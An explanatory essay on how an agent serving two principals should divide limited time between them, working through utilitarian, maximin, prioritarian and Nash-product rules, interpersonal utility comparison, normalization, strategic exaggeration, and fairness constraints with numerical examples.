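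Even if two people have identical benefit functions, an equal split of the agent's time may do no more good than an unequal one, and may do less. If each hour always did one unit of good for either person, ten hours would produce ten units however the agent divided them. If hours became more useful as they accumulated, as they might for two people learning a difficult instrument, she could do more good by concentrating them on one person. With a benefit of h² from h hours, giving one person all ten hours produces 100 units, while giving each person five produces only 50.

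Tu and colleagues prove a more general result about problems that stay the same when principals are swapped. In their model, an agent looks after several parties over many periods, and each party has a condition that changes over time. The parties affect one another only by drawing on the same limited resources. One example is a set of machines that wear out when the agent can replace only a limited number at once. The problem is symmetric if the parties have the same possible conditions, rewards and demands on the resources, and if relabelling them doesn't change the probability of any starting position.

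In a symmetric problem, the agent can make any policy even-handed without lowering the total. Suppose a policy gives Ana an expected 9 units and Ben 5. Exchanging the names gives Ana 5 and Ben 9, and averaging the two policies gives each of them 7. Tu and colleagues average over every possible relabelling of the parties, which shows that at least one of the policies with the highest total also gives everyone the same expected reward. No other policy does better under any alpha-fair rule, so an agent who cares only about the total and one who strongly dislikes inequality could both adopt it.

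The equality holds for expectations over the whole run, but in any one period the agent may replace a broken machine and leave a new one alone. Other policies might also reach the highest total while favouring one party throughout, and an agent who cares only about the total has no reason to avoid them. The result doesn't apply to Ana and Ben, because exchanging them moves the 2 and so changes the problem.

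### The case for adding up

Utilitarians think that an agent with equal concern should maximise the sum of everyone's utility. Sen reports two versions of the argument for this. The philosopher R. M. Hare held that giving equal weight to everyone's equal interests leads to utilitarianism, and Harsanyi claimed that only utilitarians avoid "unfair discrimination" between people whose needs are equally urgent.

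The example shows the force of Harsanyi's charge. At five hours each, a little extra time does Ana twice as much good as it does Ben. An agent who stops there refuses to take one unit from Ben to give Ana two, as if his good were worth twice as much as hers. She can reply that Ben has only half as much good as Ana, so his gains count for more. At two hours for Ana and eight for Ben, the ratio rises to four to one. The maximin agent, who chooses this split, can't give the same reply, because both now have 2.83 units. She has to argue that moving any time back to Ana would make Ben worse off than her, and that no gain to Ana could make up for that.

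Harsanyi also argued for the sum by imagining people who don't yet know their own position. Suppose Ana and Ben had to agree on a rule before either knew which of them would have the 2 in their formula, with an even chance for each. Each would have an expected benefit of 3.54 units under the sum, 3.35 under the product and 2.83 under maximin. If they wanted the highest expected benefit, both would choose the sum. Sheshinski and Weiss therefore call the sum egalitarian ex ante, judged by people's prospects before the outcome is known, and maximin egalitarian ex post, judged by the results.

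However, any symmetric rule would give Ana and Ben equal prospects in this story. The sum differs by making those prospects higher. Sen doubts that we can tell what people would choose in such ignorance. He also thinks it far from obvious that a prudent choice by someone who might turn out to be anybody settles what is right for people who already know who they are. Ben could likewise object that he never had a chance of being Ana.

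Sheshinski and Weiss point out a difficulty for maximin that utilitarians can use. Under maximin, an able child does worse with a less able brother than with an equally able one, and she might reasonably think this unfair. If Ana shared the agent with someone just like herself, each would get five hours and Ana would have 4.47 units. When she shares with Ben under maximin, she has 2.83. Maximizing the sum produces the opposite unfairness, because Ben would have 2.24 units if he shared with someone like himself but has 1.41 when he shares with Ana. Under the product, both have exactly what they would have with a partner like themselves. Someone who thinks that neither principal should gain or lose by the other's responsiveness therefore has a reason to prefer the product, at least when the principals' formulas have the same shape.

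### The disabled person and the monster

Sen's best-known objection to adding up utilities concerns a disabled person who gets half as much utility from any given income as another person, whom Sen calls a pleasure-wizard. An agent who maximises total utility gives the disabled person less income, which adds to his disadvantage. Ben is in the same position, since he gets half as much good as Ana from any number of hours and receives a fifth of them.

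Sen's objection concerns people who are behind in total utility and also gain less at the margin. He doesn't claim that disabled people must gain less from extra money. They could gain more, and then a utilitarian would give them more. He also doesn't claim that disadvantage must always prevail over efficiency. Anyone who gives disadvantage even a little weight of its own has rejected the utilitarian rule.

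A utilitarian can answer that helping Ben means taking hours from Ana. Moving from eight hours for Ana and two for Ben to five each would give Ben 0.82 more units and Ana 1.18 fewer, and the agent would have to explain to Ana why her larger loss counts for less than Ben's smaller gain. This reply is somewhat persuasive when the numbers are so close, but less so when Ben is in real hardship and Ana is merely very good at enjoying herself.

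Robert Nozick took the difference in responsiveness to its extreme in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined utility monsters, who gain enormously more from any sacrifice than other people lose by it, so utilitarians would have to sacrifice everyone to them. Ana could get nearly all the time with a less extreme advantage, because maximizing the sum divides the hours in proportion to c². If her c were 10 instead of 2, Ben would get about six minutes of the ten hours. If it were 100, he would get less than four seconds.

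Utilitarians often reply that nobody can really imagine a utility monster. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Richard Yetter Chappell suspects that when people try, they picture someone with a fairly modest limit on how well life can go, and rightly judge it terrible to sacrifice everyone else to make that person slightly happier. But a utility monster only has to gain a great deal from extra resources, so it can be badly off. Chappell therefore imagines one who is immortal and in constant agony. Resources that would spare an ordinary person a week of mild suffering would spare this monster a year of torture. If the resources belong to nobody yet, he thinks it quite plausible that the monster should get all of them. He grants that this is less obvious if we would have to take them from people who already have them.

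Chappell's case shows that one person's interests can properly outweigh everybody else's. It is a weaker defence of adding up interests, because the suffering monster is also the worst-off person alive, and an agent who cared only about the worst off would help him too. Chappell accepts that this may be why we react so differently to the two monsters. He takes some comfort in that explanation, since utilitarians are used to answering people who favour the worse off.

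Chappell also considers a case that tests equal shares. The monster is at −220 and nine other people are at −200. The agent has ten units of a resource, and each unit relieves two points of suffering if it goes to the monster or one point if it goes to anyone else. If each person gets one unit, the monster rises to −218 and the others to −199. If the monster gets all ten, everyone is at −200. Some people prefer equal shares. Chappell asks what could justify them when one person began with greater needs. It is hard to justify them by equal concern, because they relieve 11 points of suffering instead of 20 and leave the worst-off person worse off.

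### Separate lives

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that utilitarians go wrong in adding up benefits across people because they extend to a whole society a way of choosing that makes sense for one person. Someone may sensibly accept a dull Monday in exchange for a splendid Tuesday, since the same person has both days. If Ana and Ben were two days in one life, nobody would object to spending eight hours on the more productive day. But they are separate people, so Ana's extra benefit does not compensate Ben for what he goes without.

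The utilitarian's best answer is that when an agent moves hours from Ana to Ben, his gain doesn't compensate her either. Any division leaves someone with less than they could have had, so the separateness of persons can't by itself determine whom the agent should favor. A follower of Rawls can respond by comparing complaints one person at a time. Even at five hours each, Ana has twice as much good as Ben, so his complaint is stronger than hers.

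An agent who always satisfies the person with the strongest complaint, and measures complaints only by how badly off people are, follows maximin, which ranks results by the position of the worst-off person. (Rawls measured advantage by such things as liberties and income, not utility.) Sen objects that this ignores how much each person stands to gain or lose. A maximin agent must prefer two people at 3 and 2 to two people at 10 and 1, just as firmly as she prefers them to two people at 4 and 1. With Ana's c at 10, the maximin agent moves from equal hours to six minutes for Ana, so Ana loses 19 units and Ben gains less than one. Maximin thus has its own version of the utility monster, someone who hardly benefits from anything and so absorbs nearly all of the agent's time.

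Sen adds that maximin also ignores how many people lose, whether a million or a billion. He shows that the rule can't be softened by giving the worse-off person priority over one better-off person at a time but not over a crowd. He assumes that the rule must cover every possible set of utilities, and must rank two outcomes using only the utilities in those outcomes. Under these conditions, anyone who accepts priority over one person has to accept it over any number.

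### Priority to the worse off

The Priority View, as Parfit (1991) calls it in *Equality or Priority?*, falls between the sum and maximin. On this view, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. A large enough benefit to someone better off can still outweigh a smaller benefit to someone worse off, so a prioritarian agent, unlike a maximin agent, considers how much each person stands to gain or lose. Parfit compares the idea with declining marginal utility, because a unit of good matters less morally when it goes to someone who is already well off.

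In the example, a prioritarian could use an alpha-fair function with α above zero. This function scores each principal's benefit separately, so how much a further gain to Ben matters depends on how he is doing, not on how far he trails Ana. Parfit thinks this distinguishes priority from equality. A benefit to Ben would matter just as much if Ana didn't exist, in the same way that people at high altitudes would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody were lower down. Tu and colleagues mainly use the generalised Gini instead, which ranks people from worst off to best off and gives the largest weights to those at the bottom. An agent using it would count Ben's gains for more because he was behind somebody.

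Parfit explicitly denies that equal benefits should get equal weight regardless of who receives them. Prioritarians do not count every unit of good the same, but they apply the same scale to everyone, so they pass the symmetry test just as utilitarians do. A utilitarian may still conclude that prioritarians have given up on equal concern. But to show that equal concern requires maximizing total good, Hare and Harsanyi need the further premise that a benefit matters the same amount however well off its recipient is, which Sen and Parfit deny.

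Parfit admits that the Priority View doesn't say how much priority the worse off should have, so we must use our judgement. An agent who gives them too little is nearly a utilitarian, while one who gives them too much faces what Theron Pummer, cited by Chappell, calls a priority monster, someone so badly off that the slightest relief for him would justify great harm to everyone else.

She also has to decide what "worse off" means. Parfit distinguishes between having a worse life as a whole, being worse off now, and having more urgent needs, and he chooses to discuss cases in which the first two coincide. If Ben started five units ahead, the maximin agent would give Ana nine hours instead of two, bringing them both to 6 units. The utilitarian would still give Ana eight, because Ben's head start doesn't change how much either of them gains from an hour. Any agent who isn't a utilitarian therefore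 needs to know how her principals' lives are going apart from her help, and a trustee or a teacher who sees them only at work may have little idea.

A more basic doubt is whether utilitarians and prioritarians really disagree. The philosopher John Broome, writing about Sen's *On Ethics and Economics* in the London Review of Books, doubts that we can usefully distinguish the size of a person's gain from how much that gain should count. He thinks comparing different people's good already requires a value judgement. If he is right, an agent who decides that Ben's gain should count for as much as Ana's has decided that the gains are equally large, and she can add them up as a utilitarian would.

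Parfit needs the distinction. He assumes that rising from 99 to 100 benefits one person as much as rising from 9 to 10 benefits another, and says that otherwise we couldn't ask whether the second benefit matters more. Nagel's choice between the city and the suburb suggests that we can ask that question, since we can accept that the healthy child has more to gain and still wonder which move is more urgent. But to apply the distinction to Ana and Ben, the agent would need a measure of their gains that didn't already include a judgement about how much each gain should count.

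## Putting the principals' interests on one scale

Any such measure needs a unit that is the same size for both principals, and the example assumes one. Suppose someone records Ben's good in units half as big. His figures double, so his formula changes from √y to 2√y, although an hour does him as much good as before. An agent who adds up the figures with equal weights now gives Ana and Ben five hours each instead of eight and two. If the units are a quarter of their original size, Ben's formula becomes 4√y, and she gives Ana two hours and Ben eight.

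Her weights are equal in all three cases. Halving Ben's unit has the same effect on her choice as giving him a weight of 2, so "equal weights" means nothing until we know how a unit for Ben compares with a unit for Ana. An agent who wanted to favour Ben could do so through her choice of units while keeping the weights equal.

In his encyclopedia entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which of his friends would enjoy it most. He has to compare how much each friend would gain rather than how well off they are. An agent who maximises the sum only has to compare gains, a maximin agent only has to compare how well off people are, and a prioritarian has to compare both.

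### Measuring good by gambles

Economists often measure a person's utility by her preferences between gambles, a method developed by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose Ana is indifferent between two and a half hours for certain and a coin toss for ten hours or none. Then two and a half hours lies halfway between none and ten on her utility scale. If her preferences are consistent in certain ways, enough choices like this determine the whole scale except for its zero and its unit.

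Ana's formula and Ben's both fit this choice. In each, ten hours do twice as much good as two and a half (6.32 units against 3.16 in Ana's, 3.16 against 1.58 in Ben's). Ana and Ben would choose alike between any gambles over hours, so nobody could tell from their choices that an hour does Ana twice as much good as it does Ben.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi used utilities of this kind to argue for adding them up. He proved what is now called the aggregation theorem in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). The philosopher Hilary Greaves sets out the theorem's three conditions in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. The conditions concern prospects, which are outcomes with probabilities attached.

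- For each principal, one prospect is better than another if it has the higher expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.
- The overall ranking, which takes everyone into account, also follows expected utility.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for every principal, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

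It follows that the overall ranking matches a weighted sum of the principals' utilities, with a positive weight for each.

In one outcome, for example, Ana has 4 units of utility and Ben has 0, in another Ana has 0 and Ben has 4, and in a third they have 2 each. A coin toss between the first two gives each of them an expected 2, so the toss is exactly as good for both principals as the equal outcome. By the third condition, it is also as good overall. By the second condition, the overall value of the toss is the average of the values of its two possible outcomes. The equal outcome must therefore be worth that average, with nothing extra for being equal. The same reasoning applies to any other outcomes, so the agent's indifference curves over utilities must be straight lines.

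The economist Peter Diamond questioned the second condition in 1967, and Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, show that fixed weights can fail when the principals hold different beliefs. But even someone who accepts every condition need not weight the principals equally. The weights determine how steeply the straight line slopes down, and any downward slope is possible. If Ana's weight is 1 and Ben's is 2, the agent gives them five hours each. If Ben's weight is two-thirds instead, she gives Ana nine hours and Ben one. Any division that leaves both with some time is best for some pair of positive weights, so the theorem rules out none of these divisions.

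We could always rescale Ben's utilities to make the weights equal, but then we would be choosing his unit to suit the weights. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most weighted utilitarianism. She mentions later theorems by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont that aim to derive equal weights by adding an anonymity condition. Like the symmetry test, this condition concerns what happens when people exchange places, and we can't swap Ana's and Ben's utilities unless they are on a common scale.

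Harsanyi thought we could estimate that scale. He assumed that the same laws determine how everyone's utility depends on their circumstances and psychological characteristics. If we knew those laws, we could work out how much an hour benefits Ana and Ben. We know them poorly, so we will make mistakes, especially about people from very different backgrounds, but he replied that a mistaken comparison can still be meaningful. He thought comparisons were fairly easy for ordinary pleasures and calamities. They were harder for a group of people who claim to greatly enjoy an esoteric kind of abstract art that he does not enjoy, because he might have no way to tell whether they are deceiving themselves.

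Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, defends such comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, using Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness. If ten hours gave Ana twice as many noticeable improvements as they gave Ben, we could say she gained twice as much. This assumes every noticeable improvement matters equally, but someone with a finer sense of her own moods might notice more improvements on the way to the same contentment.

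### Sen and Weymark's objection

Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a different objection, which would remain even if everyone agreed on a common unit. Utilitarians want to add up people's good, but Harsanyi added up numbers derived from people's attitudes to gambles, and his theorem does not show that these are the same quantity.

Suppose that everyone's utility, measured by gambles, is the square root of the good in their life. A rise from 1 to 4 units of good then counts for as much as a rise from 4 to 9, since each adds one unit of utility. An agent who maximised the sum of utilities would maximise a sum of square roots of good, which is an alpha-fair function with α = ½ and gives priority to the worse off. Harsanyi's conclusion could therefore be true even though an agent who followed it would be a prioritarian.

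According to Greaves, Harsanyi never seems to have understood this objection. He replied that if we use these utilities to represent people's interests whenever we rank policies, it is odd to refuse to call them measures of welfare. Greaves defends him anyway, arguing that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" were too imprecise to tell us whether one gain to a person was exactly twice another. If so, Harsanyi was free to supply a scale, and his critics have no other exact quantity in mind that he could have confused with it. She calls the dispute a "semantic storm in a teacup". Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, accepts that a reply by Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he doubts the reply's normative force.

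Greaves's defence is plausible for small comparisons within a life, where few of us have a firm idea whether a second hour of help was worth half as much as the first. It is less plausible for large ones. A patient may refuse a risky operation because she hates gambling with her health, and still think the cure would improve her life enormously. The defence also covers only comparisons among Ana's own gains, so the agent needs something else to compare them with Ben's.

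### Scaling by rule

An agent who can't estimate the common unit might adopt a rule for setting it. The simplest, the zero-one rule, scores each principal's worst option 0 and best option 1. For both Ana and Ben, the worst option is no hours and the best is all ten. Their scores become √(x/10) and √(y/10), the 2 in Ana's formula disappears, and the sum is greatest when each gets five hours.

Sen objected that other rules are just as even-handed. For example, we could set each person's worst option at 0 and make their scores for all the options add up to 1. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how widely a person's scores spread around their average. Ana and Ben still get five hours each under this rule. If we count every division of the ten hours equally,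 the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 1.49 units for Ana's benefits and 0.75 for Ben's, so equalising them again removes the factor of 2.

The rules give different results when people's scores have different patterns. Suppose an assistant has to choose one of ten dates for two colleagues, Dora and Eli. Dora gives 1 to the five dates she can make and 0 to the other five. Eli gives 1 to his favourite, 0 to the date he dislikes most, and ½ to the other eight. Dora can't make Eli's favourite date.

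| Date | Total with equal range | Total with equal variance |
|---|---|---|
| Eli's favourite, impossible for Dora | 1 | 4.47 |
| Possible for Dora, middling for Eli | 1.5 | 4.24 |

If the scores are scaled to equal variance, the assistant chooses Eli's favourite. Dora's all-or-nothing scores are widely spread, so this rule shrinks them relative to Eli's. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think this corrects a fault in the zero-one rule, which gives too much influence to anyone who sorts the options into two extreme groups.

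They have a geometrical argument for choosing variance. Someone who gave every option the same score would have no influence on the result. If we treat a person's scores as the coordinates of a point, we can measure how far that point lies from the nearest point at which all the scores are equal. With ordinary straight-line distance, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so people with equal variances are equally far from having no influence. They admit that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right measure, and other measures lead to other rules, including equal range. They also argue that if we measure voting power by how much a person gains by casting the deciding vote, as well as how likely she is to cast it, equal variance is again the rule that treats everyone equally.

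The Nash product needs no common unit, because doubling Ben's figures doubles the product for every division of the hours. For the same reason, it can't reflect any real difference in size between Ana's benefits and Ben's. It also requires a zero point for each principal. Ben gets five hours if the agent measures his good from where he would be without her, but only about an hour and three-quarters if she also counts a five-unit head start he already had. The agent therefore still has to decide which part of Ben's good is her concern.

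### Equal stakes and equal say

Dora might complain that equal variance let Eli's mild preference prevail over her inability to come. Her complaint depends on what was at stake for her, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues chose their rule to give everyone an equal say, meaning equal influence over the decision. Principals can have an equal say even when their stakes are very unequal, that is, when the decision can make much more difference to one than to another.

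In Dworkin's case of two sick children, the zero-one rule counts one child's life and the other child's comfort both as 1, because for each child the best option is getting the drug and the worst is going without. The options tie, so the parent might as well flip a coin, which Dworkin said no parent with equal concern would do. The rule does worse in Singer's earthquake. One shot of morphine takes the victim with the gashed thigh from 0 to 1, while a second shot takes the victim with the crushed leg only part of that distance, so under the rule the rescuer gives them one shot each.

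Part of the trouble comes from scaling each decision separately. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call rules that do this narrow and prefer broad ones, which set a scale once across all the decisions an agent might face. Under a broad rule, the dying child's life can count for far more than her sister's comfort, because each child's scale also covers occasions when her own life is in danger. Narrow rules can also lead an agent to choose A over B, B over C and then C over A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that broad rules are much harder to use, since the agent must know how the current options compare with those in every other decision it might face.

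A broad rule still gives Ana and Ben scales of the same overall size. If the justification is that people's good varies by similar amounts, the rule is an estimate of their stakes, and evidence could show it to be wrong. But someone might want equal scales for fairness even if one person's good varied much more than another's. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that we might scale down a utility monster's preferences because it seems unfair for one individual to have so much influence. Their article is mostly about competing moral theories, and they mention the objection that nobody can be unfair to a theory. The appeal to fairness is stronger for Ana and Ben because they are people.

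Whether the agent should give her principals an equal say depends on why their views matter. Two people who jointly own a business and disagree about what their assistant should do have equal authority, and neither should have more influence just because they care more about the outcome. A rescuer with two patients, by contrast, is weighing their interests, and the one in agony has more at stake. Equal concern requires her to give more weight to the patient with more at stake, in proportion to the difference, even when she can only guess how large it is.

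### Principals who exaggerate

The agent will often ask her principals how much her time would help them. If she then maximises the sum of the benefits they report, Ben can raise his share from two hours to five by doubling his figures and to eight by quadrupling them. Ana can exaggerate too, and once both do, the hours go to whoever exaggerates more.

The zero-one rule prevents this kind of exaggeration because it ignores the size of the figures, but Ben can still lie about their pattern. He might claim that anything less than nine and a half hours is useless to him and that nine and a half would do everything he needs. If the agent believes him, it gets a total of 1.22 by giving him nine and a half hours and Ana the remaining thirty minutes, compared with 1 for giving Ana all ten hours. A forum post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, notes that every way of scaling people's utilities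 is vulnerable to lying if it leads to Pareto-optimal choices and makes nobody a dictator.

If Ana and Ben are the only principals and both want as many hours as they can get, a rule that never rewards lying and treats them alike must give them equal shares. If Ben's report could change his hours, he would have a reason to report whatever brings him the most. The same is true of Ana, so the rule can't base either person's hours on that person's own report. Since Ben gets whatever Ana doesn't, his hours can't depend on her report either. The shares are therefore the same whatever they report, and a rule that treats them alike gives each five hours. This argument assumes that neither loses anything by lying and that the agent uses all her time. It also fails with a third principal, because the agent could let Carla's testimony decide how Ana and Ben share some of the hours.

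Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study what happens when people do lose something by lying. In their model, a robot works for several people and learns what they want by watching them act. In one simulation, two people each take a route across a grid, and the robot infers from both routes what to pursue. The second person did best by taking the route he liked when the first wanted something he also valued, but he did better by taking a misleading route when the first wanted something worthless to him.

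The authors apply a theorem of the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show that this is hard to avoid when the demonstrations themselves matter little to people. If everyone is to have a best strategy whatever the others do, a robot that doesn't choose at random must either consider only two possible courses of action or let one person decide. (Five hours each escapes the theorem because it is a single fixed outcome.)

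Their remedy is to make people live with the choices they demonstrate. Suppose a person's favourite option is worth 0.5 to him and his second favourite 0.4. He takes many turns choosing for himself, and then the robot makes one choice for everybody. He loses at least 0.1 each time he pretends to prefer another option, and the robot's choice can't be worth more than 0.5 to him, so with six false turns he would lose more than he could gain. In a later paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) extend the idea to cases where people obtain a large enough fraction of the total reward through their own work. Ben might similarly have to spend some of his own time on the problem before the agent spent hers.

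Honest demonstrations still don't solve the unit problem. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a robot can know everybody's favourite option and still keep making choices that are bad for the group, because a favourite doesn't show how much a person would lose by missing it. They also assume that each person's rewards across all the options add up to 1, which is close to the rule Sen mentioned. They can recommend maximising the sum of everyone's rewards because this assumption already sets how one person's good compares with another's.

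Later work on AI assistants with several users has mostly set this aside. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write down a weighted sum of users' utilities, then test 26 language models on tasks where the experimenters fixed the weights and utilities in advance. They leave the general problem of combining preferences to future research. They warn that a model without an explicit rule for settling conflicts may favour the user with the most assertive wording, which would reward exaggeration, intentional or not.

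### Not knowing who gains more

If both principals claim to be the one who gains double, the agent may have no idea whom to believe. In *The Economics of Control* (1944), the economist Abba Lerner argued that such ignorance supports equal shares of income. In his review *Mr. Lerner on "The Economics of Control"*, Meade (1945) reports Lerner's claim that if each person's marginal utility of income declines, an equal division maximises probable total satisfaction, even though we can't directly compare people's satisfactions.

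Suppose the agent knows that an hour does one of her principals twice as much good as it does the other, and thinks each is equally likely to be the one who benefits more. The total is then 2√x + √y or √x + 2√y, each with probability one half. The expected total is 1.5(√x + √y), which reaches its maximum of 6.71 when each principal gets five hours. Eight hours for Ana and two for Ben would give 6.36.

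A mistaken transfer loses more than a correct one gains. Starting from equal shares, moving an hour from Ben to Ana adds 0.19 if Ana is the one who gains double, but loses 0.26 if Ben is. If the two cases are equally likely, the transfer loses on average.

Agents also disagree much less about inequality when they don't know who gains double. If a utilitarian and a maximin agent both judge a division by the average of its two possible scores, they both give Ana and Ben five hours each, as does every other agent in the alpha-fair family. Even an agent who won't assign probabilities can reach the same answer by guarding against the worst case. Equal shares guarantee a total of 6.71, whereas eight hours for Ana would produce only 5.66 if Ben gained double.

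Lerner's argument works only if marginal benefits decline, since otherwise equal shares do no better than other divisions and may do worse. The argument also assumes a fixed amount to share. People who expect equal incomes might produce less, but an agent has the same ten hours whether or not she plans to split them.

The assumption of even odds is more doubtful. Economists who followed Lerner kept a version of it. Tesfatsion describes their work as assuming that people choose a distribution before knowing their tastes, with every taste equally likely. Not knowing who gains more isn't obviously the same as thinking the chances are equal, and an agent who has met her principals usually has some idea. If she is 60 per cent confident that Ana is the one who gains double, the best division is about 5.7 hours for Ana and 4.3 for Ben. At 90 per cent, it is 7.5 and 2.5. Even weak evidence therefore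 justifies a small departure from equal shares.

Lerner's argument still requires a common unit. Saying that one of two people gains twice as much, but that we don't know which, assumes there is a fact about whose gain is larger. The argument helps an agent who can't discover that fact. If comparisons between people were meaningless, she would have nothing to assign probabilities to and no total whose expected value she could maximise.

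An agent who can find out who gains more ought to consider doing so. Knowing would let her raise the total from 6.71 to 7.07. If finding out took her an hour, the best division of the remaining nine hours would also yield 6.71. So she should investigate if she can get a reliable answer in less than an hour, and otherwise give Ana and Ben five hours each.

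## Equality as a constraint

In the divisions so far, any equality between Ana and Ben resulted from the agent's calculation. She can also settle it beforehand as a limit on what she may do, which economists call a constraint, and then produce as much good as she can within that limit. She might set a floor (a minimum for each principal), cap the gap between them, or insist on equal shares.

### An option that no weights select

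Suppose Ana and Ben have court hearings on the same day in different cities. Their agent can go with Ana, which gives Ana 10 units of benefit and Ben none, or go with Ben, which does the reverse. The agent can also advise both by telephone, which gives each 4 units. Someone designing rules for the agent might well want the agent to telephone, since both principals would then get some help.

No choice of weights will make her telephone. With a weight of 1 for each principal, going to either hearing scores 10 and telephoning scores 8. Suppose the designer changes the weights but keeps their sum at 2. Telephoning still scores 8, because Ana and Ben benefit equally from it. One of them must have a weight of at least 1, so going to that person's hearing scores at least 10.

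On a graph, maximising a weighted sum amounts to moving a straight line outwards until it touches the last available option. The line from (10, 0) to (0, 10) passes through (5, 5), so telephoning, at (4, 4), lies inside it. Whatever slope the designer gives the moving line, it reaches (10, 0) or (0, 10) after it passes (4, 4). Weighted sums select only options on the outer edge of the set, so they never select telephoning, even though it is Pareto-optimal.

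A floor of 1 unit for each principal solves the designer's problem, because only telephoning satisfies it. Inequality aversion would also work. An agent with α = ½ in effect adds the square roots of the benefits, which gives 3.16 for either hearing and 4 for telephoning, and any α above about 0.24 leads to the same choice. But an inequality-averse agent still weighs the amounts. If telephoning gave each principal only 2 units, the agent with α = ½ would go to a hearing, while the agent with the floor would still telephone.

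Designers may also want a constraint because principals won't accept the allocation with the highest total. *The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which has to reschedule flights when bad weather disrupts the day's plan. Delays cost US airlines an estimated $10 billion in the year to September 2008. Researchers had proposed many ways to minimise the total cost, but the vast majority remained unused, ostensibly because some airlines would have done worse than under existing practice. A constraint that no airline may do worse than under existing practice would remove that objection.

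When hours are divisible, as they are for Ana and Ben, weights can produce the same division as a floor. But a floor in hours is easier to check, because nobody needs to know how a unit of Ben's good compares with a unit of Ana's.

### The cost of a floor

Suppose the agent must give Ben at least four hours. She now maximises 2√x + √y subject to two constraints: the hours can't add up to more than 10, and y must be at least 4. The standard method, named after the mathematician Joseph-Louis Lagrange, attaches a price to each constraint and combines everything in one expression:

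2√x + √y + λ(10 − x − y) + μ(y − 4)

Here λ is the price of the agent's time and μ is the price of Ben's floor. At the best division, a tiny change in x or y makes no difference to this expression, which gives two conditions:

- 1/√x = λ
- 1/(2√y) + μ = λ

Without the floor, Ben would get only two hours, so the agent raises him to four and no higher, which leaves six for Ana. Putting x = 6 and y = 4 into the conditions gives λ ≈ 0.41 and μ ≈ 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. The total is 6.90 units, compared with 7.07 without the floor.

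μ is the floor's shadow price, the rate at which the best achievable total would rise if the floor were lowered slightly. Lowering it by six minutes would add about 0.016 units to the total. The shadow price only approximates the effect of larger changes. Lowering the floor to three hours would add 0.12 units, and raising it to five would subtract 0.19. A floor of one hour has a shadow price of zero because Ben would get more than that anyway, and economists call such a constraint non-binding.

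At the margin, time beyond the agent's ten hours would be worth about 0.41 units per hour with the floor in place, but only 0.35 without it, because extra time helps Ana more when she has six hours than when she has eight.

A weight of 2√y/√x on Ben would have produced the same division, because it makes his weighted marginal benefit equal to Ana's marginal benefit.

| Ben's floor | Ana's hours | Ben's hours | Total good | Shadow price per hour | Equivalent weight on Ben |
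|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 7.07 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 hours | 6 | 4 | 6.90 | 0.16 | 1.63 |
| 5 hours (equal shares) | 5 | 5 | 6.71 | 0.22 | 2 |
| 8 hours (equal results) | 2 | 8 | 5.66 | 0.53 | 4 |

Requiring equal shares thus has the same effect as giving Ben twice Ana's weight, but only for these benefit functions. If Ana's formula were 3√x, the agent would have to give Ben three times Ana's weight to keep the hours equal, whereas the rule "five hours each" would not need to change.

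A cap on the gap can produce the same allocation as a floor. If Ana may have at most two hours more than Ben, the agent again gives Ana six hours and Ben four. But caps can require waste. Suppose the agent in the court case gets a better telephone line, which would raise Ana's benefit to 5 units and leave Ben's at 4. A rule requiring exactly equal results forbids the agent to use it. An agent with equal concern has to count the better line as an improvement, because it helps Ana without harming Ben. A strict cap can therefore force the agent to act against her concern for both of them, which a floor never does.

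Floors, however, may be impossible to meet. Guaranteeing Ana and Ben 3 units each would take two and a quarter hours for Ana and nine for Ben, but the agent has only ten. A weighted sum always ranks the available options, whereas floors also require a rule for which ones to relax when the agent can't meet them all.

### Does a binding constraint show unequal concern?

With the hours split six and four, a little more time would do Ana 0.41 units of good per hour and Ben 0.25. An agent who refuses to move time to Ana seems to count Ben's good for more. Someone might conclude from the table that the agent cares 1.63 times as much about Ben as about Ana.

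That conclusion depends on whom the floor protects. Suppose the rule is that every principal gets at least four hours. If Ana and Ben exchanged situations, the rule would protect Ana, and the agent would give her four hours and Ben six, so the agent passes the symmetry test. The equivalent weight of 1.63 applies to whoever gains less from the agent's time, so it doesn't measure the agent's concern for Ben as a person. If the floor protected Ben by name and nothing about his interests explained it, the agent would fail the test. We would then have to ask whether she favours him or has some separate reason, such as a promise, to give him those hours.

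An agent with a floor also behaves differently from one who really gives Ben a weight of 1.63. Both divide ten hours the same way, but not twenty. The agent with the floor gives all ten extra hours to Ana, who then has sixteen to Ben's four, because four hours is now exactly what Ben would have received without a floor. The agent who gives Ben more weight gives Ana twelve hours and Ben eight. If greater concern for Ben explained the extra time he got from the first agent, we would expect him to get some of the new hours too.

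The difference is even clearer when the floor takes more from Ana. If her formula were 100√x, the agent with the floor would still give Ben four hours, even though Ana would gain from more time at a rate of about 20 units per hour. The agent would give up any amount of Ana's good to keep Ben at four hours, but would not take a minute from Ana to give him more. Concern seldom stops so abruptly, but a commitment often does, since someone who promised four hours has kept her word once she has given them.

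An abrupt stop might also occur because Ben needs four hours of help to keep his home. Then the smooth formula √y was wrong, because his benefit jumps at the fourth hour. A floor would roughly account for that jump, and an agent with a more accurate benefit function might choose four hours without a constraint.

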